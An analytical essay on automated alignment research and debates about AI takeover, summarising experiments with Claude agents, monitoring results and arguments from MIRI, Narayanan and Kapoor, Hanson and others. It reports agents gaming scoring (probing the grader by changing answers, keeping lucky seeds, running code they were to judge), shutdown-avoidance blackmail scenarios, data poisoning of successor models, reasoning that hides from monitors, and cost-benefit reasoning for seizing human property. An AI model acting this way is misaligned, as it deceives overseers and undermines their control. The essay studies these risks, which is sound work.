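gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is what the same student achieves after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the best score is 80 percent, a student that recovers 23 percent of the gap between them is right 64.6 percent of the time, and one that recovers 97 percent is right 79.4 percent of the time.

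Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97 percent. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Each agent proposed its own ideas, wrote the code, trained models and sent its answers to a server that returned a score. The agents shared results on a forum and could copy one another's code. People gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans had. The agents also did worse with a fixed workflow, because those that could choose their own steps tried a small test before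 running a full one.

One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78 percent of the gap, starts with the strong model's own prediction for each pair of replies. It then estimates how often the teacher is wrong in different kinds of cases, combines the teacher's label with the strong model's prediction into a best guess at the right label, and trains the student on those guesses. The method uses the student's answers to improve the estimates for another round. Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

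Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the methods transferred unevenly. The best one recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics and 47 percent on code, still double the human result. The second-best recovered 75 percent on mathematics but made the student worse on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspected that their way of getting the model's opinions was too crude, but they also concluded that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

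The agents cheated too. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge, or trained many models from different random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Some found the correct label by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had worked hard to remove shortcuts but had predicted none of these. They disqualified the cheating entries they found, but the agents found new tricks after the old ones were patched.

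The comparison also favored the agents, which had 800 hours to look for new methods and could check their score as often as they liked, while the humans spent a week tuning existing ones. The 97 percent therefore probably overstates the agents' success somewhat, and the 94 percent on mathematics is better evidence that they had found something real. Humans had chosen the problem, built the datasets and decided what counted as success. Anthropic picked this problem because progress on it can be measured with a single number, and acknowledges that most alignment problems are much messier.

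### From one problem to ten

A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, studied work closer to what AI companies need. Claude Opus 4.8 agents trained small models to avoid ten known failures, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents could not train on the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method with no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall.

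The agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. Their methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When they had only one benchmark to improve, the result did not generalise.

On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while ideas from six experienced safety researchers averaged 20 percent. The best human idea came much closer, and Claude's best method scored only 20 percent better than it. The humans had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, which suggests that they can work without expert direction when the goal is this clear.

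Anthropic also tried the method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, spent 60 hours correcting it and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This partly answers April's failure with Sonnet 4. However, nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks, and Sonnet 5 is far closer in ability to Opus 4.8 than people would be to a superintelligence.

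### Does good behaviour carry over?

A computer can check many of the goals in capability research, such as making a program run faster or solving more math problems. Alignment is harder to score because a model may behave well in a test and badly elsewhere. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that all such tests are proxies, since nobody can put a model in every situation it might encounter. Models are also getting better at noticing artificial tests. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of the severe misalignment behind some of Claude's cybersecurity incidents.

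Automated researchers could still succeed if good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to very different ones. Their work on failures that people know how to measure would then also help with failures that people can't measure. Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether this happens.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI system can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

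The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice, though these did not resemble the test. Three million tokens of them reduced misbehaviour to about 1 percent, as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios did, and the model also did better on a broader audit. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants it to behave, and stories about admirable AI characters. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and in further tests the benefits of training on such documents survived later reinforcement learning. Related work by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could adopt different values after identical fine-tuning, depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand. Developers therefore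 have some control over how alignment training generalises.

But Kutasov and colleagues also warn that training directly on scenarios like the test can make a model look safe without making it much safer in other situations. An automated researcher that has only the test score could not distinguish this training from training that improves safety more broadly, and might choose the worse method if it scored slightly higher. Hidden benchmarks help, as they did in the August experiment, but people have to think of the right ones.

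Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who works at the same company, was gloomier in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not a controlled experiment, but it draws on experience with newer models than the ones Kutasov and colleagues mainly tested. The two accounts are compatible, since some training can carry over well even if developers can't yet count on it. Lindsey's judgement probably matters more for automated alignment research, because the plan depends on methods that keep working on models nobody has built yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, expressed a similar worry in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He thought most current models were pretty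 well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

### Can people trust the results?

A misaligned AI doing research could do more damage than an incompetent one. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. They might write training data that subtly favours their own goals, or do excellent work on capabilities and quietly mediocre work on safety. Poisoned data could be hard to spot. In a 2025 experiment on "subliminal learning", a model that preferred owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This worked when both models started from the same base model, as often happens when a company uses one version of a model to help train the next.

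Monitoring can catch some of this. In the August experiment, one copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of other copies at work and found attempts to cheat in 39 (2.4 percent). Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. But that safeguard is weakening. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that is a copy of the model it monitors may also share its faults.

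People therefore still have to judge the work, so safety research could fall behind capability research. Suppose an alignment project and a capability project each need nine months of research and one month of checking. If AI does the research a hundred times faster but people still have to check the alignment results, the alignment project takes about 1.1 months. If a computer can also check the capability results a hundred times faster, the capability project takes three days. Capability research would then move about eleven times as fast as alignment research.

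Wen and colleagues expect evaluation to replace new ideas as the main bottleneck, and they foresee an "alien science" whose results people can no longer easily verify. They hope better weak-to-strong methods would help by letting people train AI researchers on problems without a clear score. This is the most promising answer to the difficulty, but their experiment had two advantages that people supervising a superintelligence might lack: the students had no reason to mislead their teacher, and the researchers had the correct answers to check them against.

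If checking became impossible, the remaining option would be to let AI systems decide what counts as aligned. According to thezvi in *Being Against Handoverism*, Leike rejects such a handover. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, also wants people to keep control, with trustworthy AI systems watching the others. But his approach requires a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

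### How much AI labour safety would need

Nobody knows what share of AI labour would have to go to safety, but a simple calculation shows what it depends on. Let k be the amount of safety work needed for each unit of capability work, and let q be how productive AI is at safety work compared with capability work. Safety keeps up when its share of the labour is at least:

k / (k + q)

If safety needs as much work as capabilities and AI is equally good at both, 50 percent of AI labour must go to safety for it to keep up. If AI is only a quarter as productive at safety, the share rises to 80 percent. If safety needs just a tenth as much work, the share is 9 percent when AI is equally good at both and 29 percent when it is a quarter as productive at safety. These figures assume that more AI labour always helps. Where human checking is the bottleneck, even putting all AI labour into safety would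 not be enough, and capability research would have to slow down.

Anthropic publishes estimates of how much of its research Claude leads, but there seems to be no public breakdown of that work into safety and capabilities. Amodei says only that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. Mathur reports that in November 2026 it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. That is about 2 percent of its 5,300 employees, a figure from The Week's *Anthropic*, and an unknown number were already doing such work. The company has also promised not to use each new frontier model for capability research during the first 14 days after training. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is nearly speechless at how inadequate this offer is.

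In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team's work over four years. *Fortune* reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received anything close to that amount.

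## The view that humans would stay in charge

Successionists would accept humans losing control of the future, and some people who expect to die without better medicine would risk that loss. Many others who welcome rapid progress don't expect humans to lose control. Some of them see using AI to build better AI as ordinary toolmaking. Others expect AI to spread through society slowly enough for institutions to keep control of it. A few economists and technologists argue that AI systems would gain more by trading with people than by robbing them.

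### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball makes the toolmaking argument in *Iron Makes Iron*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in November 2026. Ball advised the White House on AI in 2025 and now works at OpenAI, but he speaks only for himself in the piece. He uses the term "weak recursion" for cases where a technology is a key input for making more and better versions of itself. For example, Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, and railways carried the equipment for building more railways. Ball thinks most technologies develop this way.

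In strong recursion, or full RSI, a technology plans and develops its successor by itself. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened. He doesn't think human generations are an exception, because parents pass on knowledge but do not design their children's brains to be better than their own.

Ball was responding to a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The study found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some people in AI safety said the result made them feel physically ill. Ball suspects that human researchers usually specify these tasks, following objectives their managers set, so he sees plenty of evidence for weak recursion and almost none for strong recursion. He also says AI companies have greatly increased the compute their models use to write code and design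 experiments, so the loop still depends on how much money people put into it.

He thinks weak recursion could soon make AI improve faster than ever before and increase the dangers in fields such as cryptography and biomedicine. He would require the largest companies to disclose cases of misalignment, undergo safety audits and let outside evaluators work inside their development teams. But he opposes a ban on using AI to build better AI, because the same abilities could produce new medicines and materials, and because every leading company relies on AI for its safety work.

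Ball supports AI-driven research on the condition that people control AI's development "not just in name but in actual fact", however useful AI becomes. He wants laws and norms that enforce this worldwide. He argues that people should stay in control, not that they will, so someone who expects companies to hand over control anyway could agree with almost everything in the essay and still be alarmed.

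### From helping to deciding

A smith decides what each iron tool is for, but an AI system can itself propose what to build next. A company could therefore move from weak to strong recursion without inventing a new kind of machine.

Suppose an AI system proposes 50 experiments a day, and a research manager reads them all and rejects half. A year later it proposes 1,000 a day, and the manager reads only the 50 that another AI system ranks highest. The manager now rejects very few, and each review delays the work, so the company lets experiments start unless somebody objects. Nobody decided to hand over the research, and the manager still sets the goal. But the goal may be as broad as making the next model better at science, which leaves nearly every important choice to the AI.

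Nine months before his essay on iron, Ball described a similar situation in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, where he imagined a Bugatti that learns to fly. The people in the car can explain how it flies, and they steer it with a joystick, but the car built the joystick and no human wrote the specifications. It is hard to say whether they have practical control, because they depend on the car's own documents to know what it does.

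Investors are also funding strong recursion. In *Recursive Superintelligence*, the venture capital firm GV explains why it co-led a $650 million investment in a company of that name, which aims to close the self-improvement loop by teaching AI to improve its own code. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) similarly forecasts that AI research will be automated from end to end, but he calls this a "reluctant view" and isn't sure society is ready.

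Ball can answer that a gradual change gives people time to notice it. Evaluators inside a company could record how often its staff overrule the AI and what happens when they do. For this to work, the law would need to define practical control in a way that outsiders can check. The definition might require that staff be able to explain the main changes to a model without relying on the AI's own account, and to return to an older model without ruining the company. Without such a rule, companies seem likely to drift towards strong recursion, because each step saves time and a company that refuses may fall behind.

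### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason to expect people to keep control. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should control, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

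Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is how well a system performs tasks, from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. A bank clerk who can approve payments has more power over money than a highly capable AI system without access to an account. Narayanan and Kapoor think humans get their power mostly from tools, so better AI can make people more powerful too. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they conclude that AI development has no critical point at which people can no longer stay in control.

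*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that recursive self-improvement would not remove many of the limits on AI's power, because those limits lie outside the system. For example, rewriting its own code doesn't give an AI system a factory or permission to run a clinical trial.

They also think people can control AI systems without first aligning them, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. Their methods include monitoring, audits, automatic shut-offs and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. For example, an AI that handles invoices might be able to prepare a payment but not send it.

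Some capabilities, however, are ways of getting power. An AI system that is good at hacking may be able to send a payment without being given access to the account, and one that is good at persuasion may get a clerk to send it. According to a column in Mint, technology companies have reported models hacking other systems and deceiving the people who oversee them, and have admitted that smarter models are harder to monitor. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that access matters, and defenders can close a hacked account, but these reports give reason to doubt that control will be easy.

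People may also give AI power willingly. In 2026, Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that cognitive work is like a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result, which includes checking it and being accountable for it. He said AI now writes most code but has shrunk only the middle layer, while the outer layers have grown to fill the time saved. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk asked why companies built around AI from the start couldn't automate much of the rest within ten years.

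The need for an accountable human is a real obstacle to handing decisions to AI, since courts and customers want someone to blame. But a person who signs off on work they can't judge is responsible for it without controlling it. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions of a chief executive like Apple's Tim Cook. If that happened across the economy, AI could count as a normal technology even as people gradually lost the ability to direct it.

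### Whether slow adoption protects people

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Researchers first have to invent a method, then companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each of these stages can only happen so fast. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the high cost of doing so is widely known.

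The economist Tyler Cowen expects a somewhat faster change. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, Cowen (2026) says that the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well, and he thinks AI will take less time than that but more than a year or two. He expects that people will have to rebuild all their institutions and warns them not to assume they will do it well.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor support their view with usage figures. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 percent between 2023 and 2024. These figures show that people may not use a technology even when they have access to it, but they are too old to show how fast adoption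 was in late 2026.

Slow adoption would help people stay in control by giving courts, regulators and voters time to respond. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI, for example, keeps its doctors in charge during that time. But slow adoption elsewhere does little to keep people in charge of research at AI companies such as OpenAI, which can use a new model for that research as soon as they have trained it.

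Attackers don't have to reorganise a company before they can use AI to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged this about criminals and hostile states in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). It is also true of a general who uses AI to plan a coup, or of an AI system that has escaped its developers' control.

Their remedy is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They want AI-assisted security testing for hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They prefer this to restricting AI models because models that anyone can download are at most months behind the best ones. Software tools have found security flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did. But Narayanan and Kapoor recall a period when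 15-year-olds could take down leading websites, and admit that governments have done little to build resilience.

Slow adoption may even favour the attacker. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that AI able to design a deadly virus could also help develop a vaccine against all such viruses. That may be true, but the vaccine would have to go through trials, factories and clinics, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slow.

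Some people would rely on spreading AI widely instead. On recursive self-improvement, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), wants to "open it up and democratize it as much as possible" rather than slow it down. He worries most about a company that uses the best model for its own research but doesn't let others do the same. Wide access would make it harder for any one company to dominate, but it would also give more people the means to attack.

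Narayanan and Kapoor say that their framework would hold even if AI could improve itself, but a footnote to their guide says they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. They don't think it is close. In August 2026 they and other researchers published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al.), in which AI agents tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and the test measures how far off automated research is but doesn't address who would be in control once it arrived.

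### Why AI systems might prefer to trade

Robin Hanson thinks people could live well on what they own even if AI systems become far more capable than people and have goals of their own, as long as those systems keep the peace with people under the same laws that they use among themselves. In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, he compared the future to a country that people choose to retire to. Retirees have little work to offer, so they should care more about whether the locals respect property than whether the locals share their values.

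Matthew Barnett, the Mechanize co-founder who opposes a pause, argued in his 2024 essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* that an AI that can't own anything or make contracts has little to lose by deceiving its owners or rebelling, because it has no lawful way to pursue its own goals. If it could earn and keep money, it would have a reason to preserve the legal system that protects its property. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein reached a similar conclusion that year in *AI Rights for Human Safety*.

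Trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can produce 100 designs or carry out 20 building inspections in an hour, while a person can produce 1 design or carry out 2 inspections. In the time one inspection takes, the AI could make 5 designs, but the person could make only half of one. Both gain if the AI gives the person 2 designs for each inspection.

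In ten hours, the person carries out 20 inspections and gets 40 designs in return, instead of the 10 they could have made themselves. This saves the AI an hour, in which it makes 100 designs. It gives 40 of them to the person, so it gains 60. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it doesn't require the AI to care about the person.

Conflict also destroys things that both sides want. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1995 that, because of these losses, there is normally some agreement that both sides should prefer to fighting. An AI system that could win a war against humanity might still achieve more of its goals through a bargain.

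### When trade stops protecting people

Now suppose the AI becomes five times faster at inspections. An inspection then takes it only as long as 1 design, so it won't trade more than 1 design for an inspection. If it trades three quarters of a design for each inspection, the person earns 15 designs in ten hours, and the AI gains only 5.

If food, housing and energy for those ten hours cost as much as 8 designs, the person can live on this wage. But AI systems also need land and electricity, and their demand may drive up the price of both. If the person's living costs rise to 30 designs, inspections are still the best use of their time, but even the highest wage the AI would pay, 20 designs, is too low to live on.

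Something like this happened to horses. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark observed that England's working horses could always have stayed employed at some wage after engines arrived, but that wage became too low to pay for their feed.

Unlike horses, people own land, houses and shares, and rising land prices would make landowners richer. Hanson's argument therefore relies on property rather than wages, but property would help only people who own it or receive support from those who do. AI systems could also take that property.

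Whether they would do better by taking it depends on the numbers. Let S be the value of what people own, p the chance that a seizure succeeds, C the cost of attempting one, and T what the AI systems gain from continued trade. Seizure pays when:

p × S − C > T

Suppose a successful seizure would bring AI systems 1,000, the chance of success is 50 percent, and they would lose 400 in the attempt either way. Seizure would then bring in 100 on average, so they would be better off trading if trade brought in 300. If the chance of success rises to 95 percent, the loss falls to 50 and the gain from trade falls to 100, seizure brings in 900 on average and becomes the better option. These changes would probably happen together, because an AI system that gets better at everything needs human work less and is more likely to win.

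Fearon also explained why two sides may fight even when a bargain would be better for both. One reason is that a side whose power is growing can't credibly promise not to use it later. People who expected AI systems to become more powerful than them within months might try to shut the systems down first, and the systems would have reason to act before being shut down. The argument from trade therefore works best in a slow takeoff, when both sides have time to build institutions they can trust, which makes it harder to use in support of rapid progress.

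### Whether law protects people without power

Hanson answers that C includes more than the losses from fighting. AI systems would also hold property and make contracts with one another, and if they robbed humans, each would have to consider that it might be robbed next. This would give them a reason to uphold the law for everyone, including humans.

The historical evidence for this is mixed. Retired people keep their savings and receive pensions in most rich countries, although they do little paid work and could not defend their property by force. But retirees can vote, and the workers who support them have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas AI systems would not expect to become human.

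The Cherokee fared much worse. In 1832, the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory. Georgia distributed the land to its own citizens by lottery anyway, and in 1838 the US Army forced the Cherokee to leave. Thousands died. Property rights among white Americans did not collapse, because they could see that the exception did not cover them. AI systems could similarly respect one another's property while taking what belongs to humans.

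Defenders can reply that the Cherokee were outside the American legal system, whereas people would write the laws under which AI systems develop. If humans and AI systems owned shares in the same companies, it would also be harder to rob one group without hurting the other. And in a much richer economy, keeping every human comfortable might cost too little to be worth breaking the law over. These are good reasons to think that a seizure isn't inevitable. They would be more reassuring if AI systems were also committed to the law regardless of what they gained from it, but creating that commitment is an alignment problem.

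Even if AI systems never broke a law, people could lose control. Suppose humans own 99 percent of all wealth and AI systems own 1 percent, but AI wealth grows 10 percent a year relative to human wealth. AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 48 years, and humans would own less than 1 percent after a century. Humans might be richer than ever throughout, but AI systems could use their growing share to buy influence over governments and the media.

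A law against AI systems owning property would prevent this, but it would also remove the reason Barnett gives for AI systems to cooperate. Hanson can accept the outcome more easily than most people because he regards AI systems as our descendants. People who want humans to keep making the decisions would need to limit what wealth can buy, for example by reserving votes and public offices for humans, while humans still had the power to enforce those limits.

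## The view that a fast takeoff would take power from humans

Property law and limits on what wealth can buy protect people only while somebody can enforce them. Opponents of a fast takeoff give two reasons to expect that people would lose that ability. One is that AI systems would seize control. The other is that institutions would stop serving people they no longer needed, even if no AI system tried to seize control.

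### The takeover argument

Losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) outlines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president, makes the same case more briefly in MIRI's *The Problem*. The argument has four steps:

- AI will not stop at human-level ability.
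- Highly capable AI will pursue goals persistently.
- Those goals will not be the ones its developers intended.
- Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and without people who can switch the AI off, and a capable enough AI could get both despite human resistance.

For the first step, MIRI points to the board game Go. Within about a year, programs went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can add chips to an AI far more easily than evolution can enlarge a skull. This is good evidence that human ability is not an upper limit. It is weaker evidence of how soon AI would surpass people at running a company or a war, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner.

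MIRI uses "goal" to mean only that a system keeps acting on the world until it gets a particular result. The chess program Stockfish finds another plan when its opponent blocks one, though it has no feelings about winning. Long projects require the same persistence because something always goes wrong, so companies have a strong incentive to train AI systems to persist. MIRI worries that a system that works around every obstacle will also work around people.

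The third step relies on how developers train AI. They reward behaviour that scores well rather than writing goals into the model, and many different goals can lead to the same good scores. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste helped when food was scarce, but now it leads people to eat junk food. Simple AI systems have made similar mistakes. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

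The last step is known as instrumental convergence. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, to prevent people from changing its goal and to acquire resources, even if it doesn't hate anyone. The book's companion page *Instrumental Convergence* compares this to drivers who have different destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel. The AI would also have a reason to stop people from building a rival superintelligence, and since it can't choose when they might succeed, it might act before it is ready. Some early takeover attempts might therefore fail and serve as a warning, provided there is a period when AI systems are capable enough to try but not to succeed.

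MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith more cautiously divides the argument into six claims about the years up to 2070. The claims are that people will be able to build powerful AI agents, that they will have strong incentives to do so, that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use, that some misaligned agents will seek power over people, that this will grow into the disempowerment of all humanity, and that this disempowerment will be a catastrophe. If each claim is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, all six together are only 26 percent likely. For all six to be 90 percent likely, each would have to be about 98 percent likely. The total risk could be higher than this calculation gives if there are other routes to the same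 outcome.

### Useful power and catastrophic power-seeking

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power may help with many goals but denies that this makes a takeover likely. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The takeover argument therefore depends on the much stronger claim that a wide range of AI systems would pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

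Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will seek power. In the best-known model, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), an agent has power if it can reach valuable states in the future. Suppose an agent can shut down or reach one of 99 other outcomes, and its goals are chosen at random so that each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Shutting down is then best only 1 percent of the time. But training doesn't pick goals at random, and keeping options open is far less extreme than conquering the world. Thorstad concludes that these theorems don't show that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humans.

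Almost any AI system will be misaligned to some degree. Thorstad's example is a system that gives slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea. A takeover requires far worse misalignment, such as a system that gives much too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight to another goal that it accepts disempowerment to achieve it.

Whether an AI has reason to disempower humanity can depend on how capable it is. Suppose an AI values every theorem it proves at 1 and the disempowerment of humanity at minus 1 million. If seizing the world's computers would let it prove another 10,000 theorems, it has no reason to do so. If it later becomes able to prove a billion more that way, it does have a reason, even though its values haven't changed. An AI that ruled out takeover whatever the benefit would never have such a reason, and neither would one that wanted only a small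 number of theorems. Good behaviour from a weak system therefore doesn't show that its values would be safe in a stronger one.

Thorstad thinks modern language models are unlikely to have such extreme goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would do this, the model refused and explained why. He expects the mistakes of simple game-playing agents to become rarer as AI systems learn from a wider range of situations.

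MIRI replies that a system can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values. This is right, but understanding human values may still help a system acquire them. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that models learn what people mean by honesty or harmlessness early in their development, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motivations. Evolution could not make our ancestors desire genetic fitness in this way, because they had no concept of it. The comparison with evolution is therefore weaker than MIRI suggests, though nobody can say by how much.

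Thorstad may also be asking for more than the takeover argument needs. If 100 separately trained systems each had a 1 percent chance of developing such extreme aims, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did. The others could help people stop it, unless it was far more capable than they were. Copies of a single model would offer much less protection, because they would probably all have the same aims.

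Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that the weakest part of the case is the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring enough power to kill everyone. It predicts that AI will transform the world much less than Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and that people will find it much easier to stay in control. The usual reply is that a single company could run the equivalent of millions of expert researchers, so a superhuman AI would have far more than one genius's abilities. Even so, whether resistance fails depends on how far the AI is ahead of other systems. An AI slightly better than the best human hackers would face defenders with AI systems of their own, but one that was years ahead of everything else might face no serious opposition.

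### The gradual argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose power without any such conflict, because even incremental progress in AI could undermine human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

The argument starts from the claim that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers. Cultures need people to pass them on, so a culture that ruins its members tends to disappear. For example, the Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, have almost died out.

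The next premise is that AI will be able to do most of this work better or more cheaply than people. A government could then raise its revenue from automated companies and replace its police and civil servants with AI systems. It could ignore a general strike, because nearly all work would continue. Ideas that are bad for people could also spread more easily, since AI systems would produce most of the culture and would not suffer the consequences.

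The paper also argues that losses in one area would lead to losses in others. People with less income have less political influence, and a government that no longer depends on them has less reason to protect their income. If most of what they read and watch comes from AI, it may persuade them that handing over more decisions is sensible. In the end they might be unable to reverse any of this.

Oil-rich countries offer a partial test, because their governments can raise money without taxing most of their citizens. Political scientists have long debated whether this makes governments less accountable. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive if they are in place early enough. The test is only partial because Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, army and oil industry.

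### Would everyone lose power?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the argument either depends on misaligned AI or leads to a different outcome, in which a few people hold most of the power. Even if nobody earned a wage, people would still own companies and land, and AI systems could invest on their behalf. If the AI systems earned money, governments could tax it. People would still decide which films and books to pay for, so they would keep some control over culture.

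Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose power if their AI systems were aligned. There are only a few dozen of them, and truthful AI advisers could warn them about what was coming. He thinks all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also expects people to have time, and help from AI, to respond to a gradual loss of power.

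One of the paper's authors replied that people often keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its distant predecessors collected money that kings could spend, but the present king has almost no say in how the government uses the revenue. The author expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution, while the people nominally in charge approve whatever it does. He also doubts that consumers could steer culture, because culture shapes what they want.

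Another commenter argued that the British monarchy's loss of power was closer to a series of takeovers than to gradual disempowerment. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up their remaining powers after seeing what happened to those who resisted. The commenter acknowledged that writers and philosophers had also genuinely persuaded some aristocrats to give up power, which is closer to the paper's concern about AI-made culture.

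The main disagreement is about whether keeping humans in charge creates a lasting competitive disadvantage. Suppose two companies are equally powerful, and one gives up a tenth of its power, once, to make sure that its AI systems work for its owners. That company still has 47 percent of their combined power, and its share stays there if both then grow at the same rate. But if human control reduces its power relative to the other company by a tenth every year, its share falls to about 11 percent after 20 years and 0.5 percent after 50. Davidson's position is plausible if owners can let an aligned AI compete freely and collect the profits later. The paper is more likely to be right if owners have to keep checking the AI's work, or if the safest systems are always less competitive.

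Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, has a different objection, which is that he thinks the gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. They leave out that people who lose their jobs or influence can organise, vote and strike, and that governments can change course. He finds it implausible that whole societies would slide towards disaster without thinking about their situation or putting up serious opposition.

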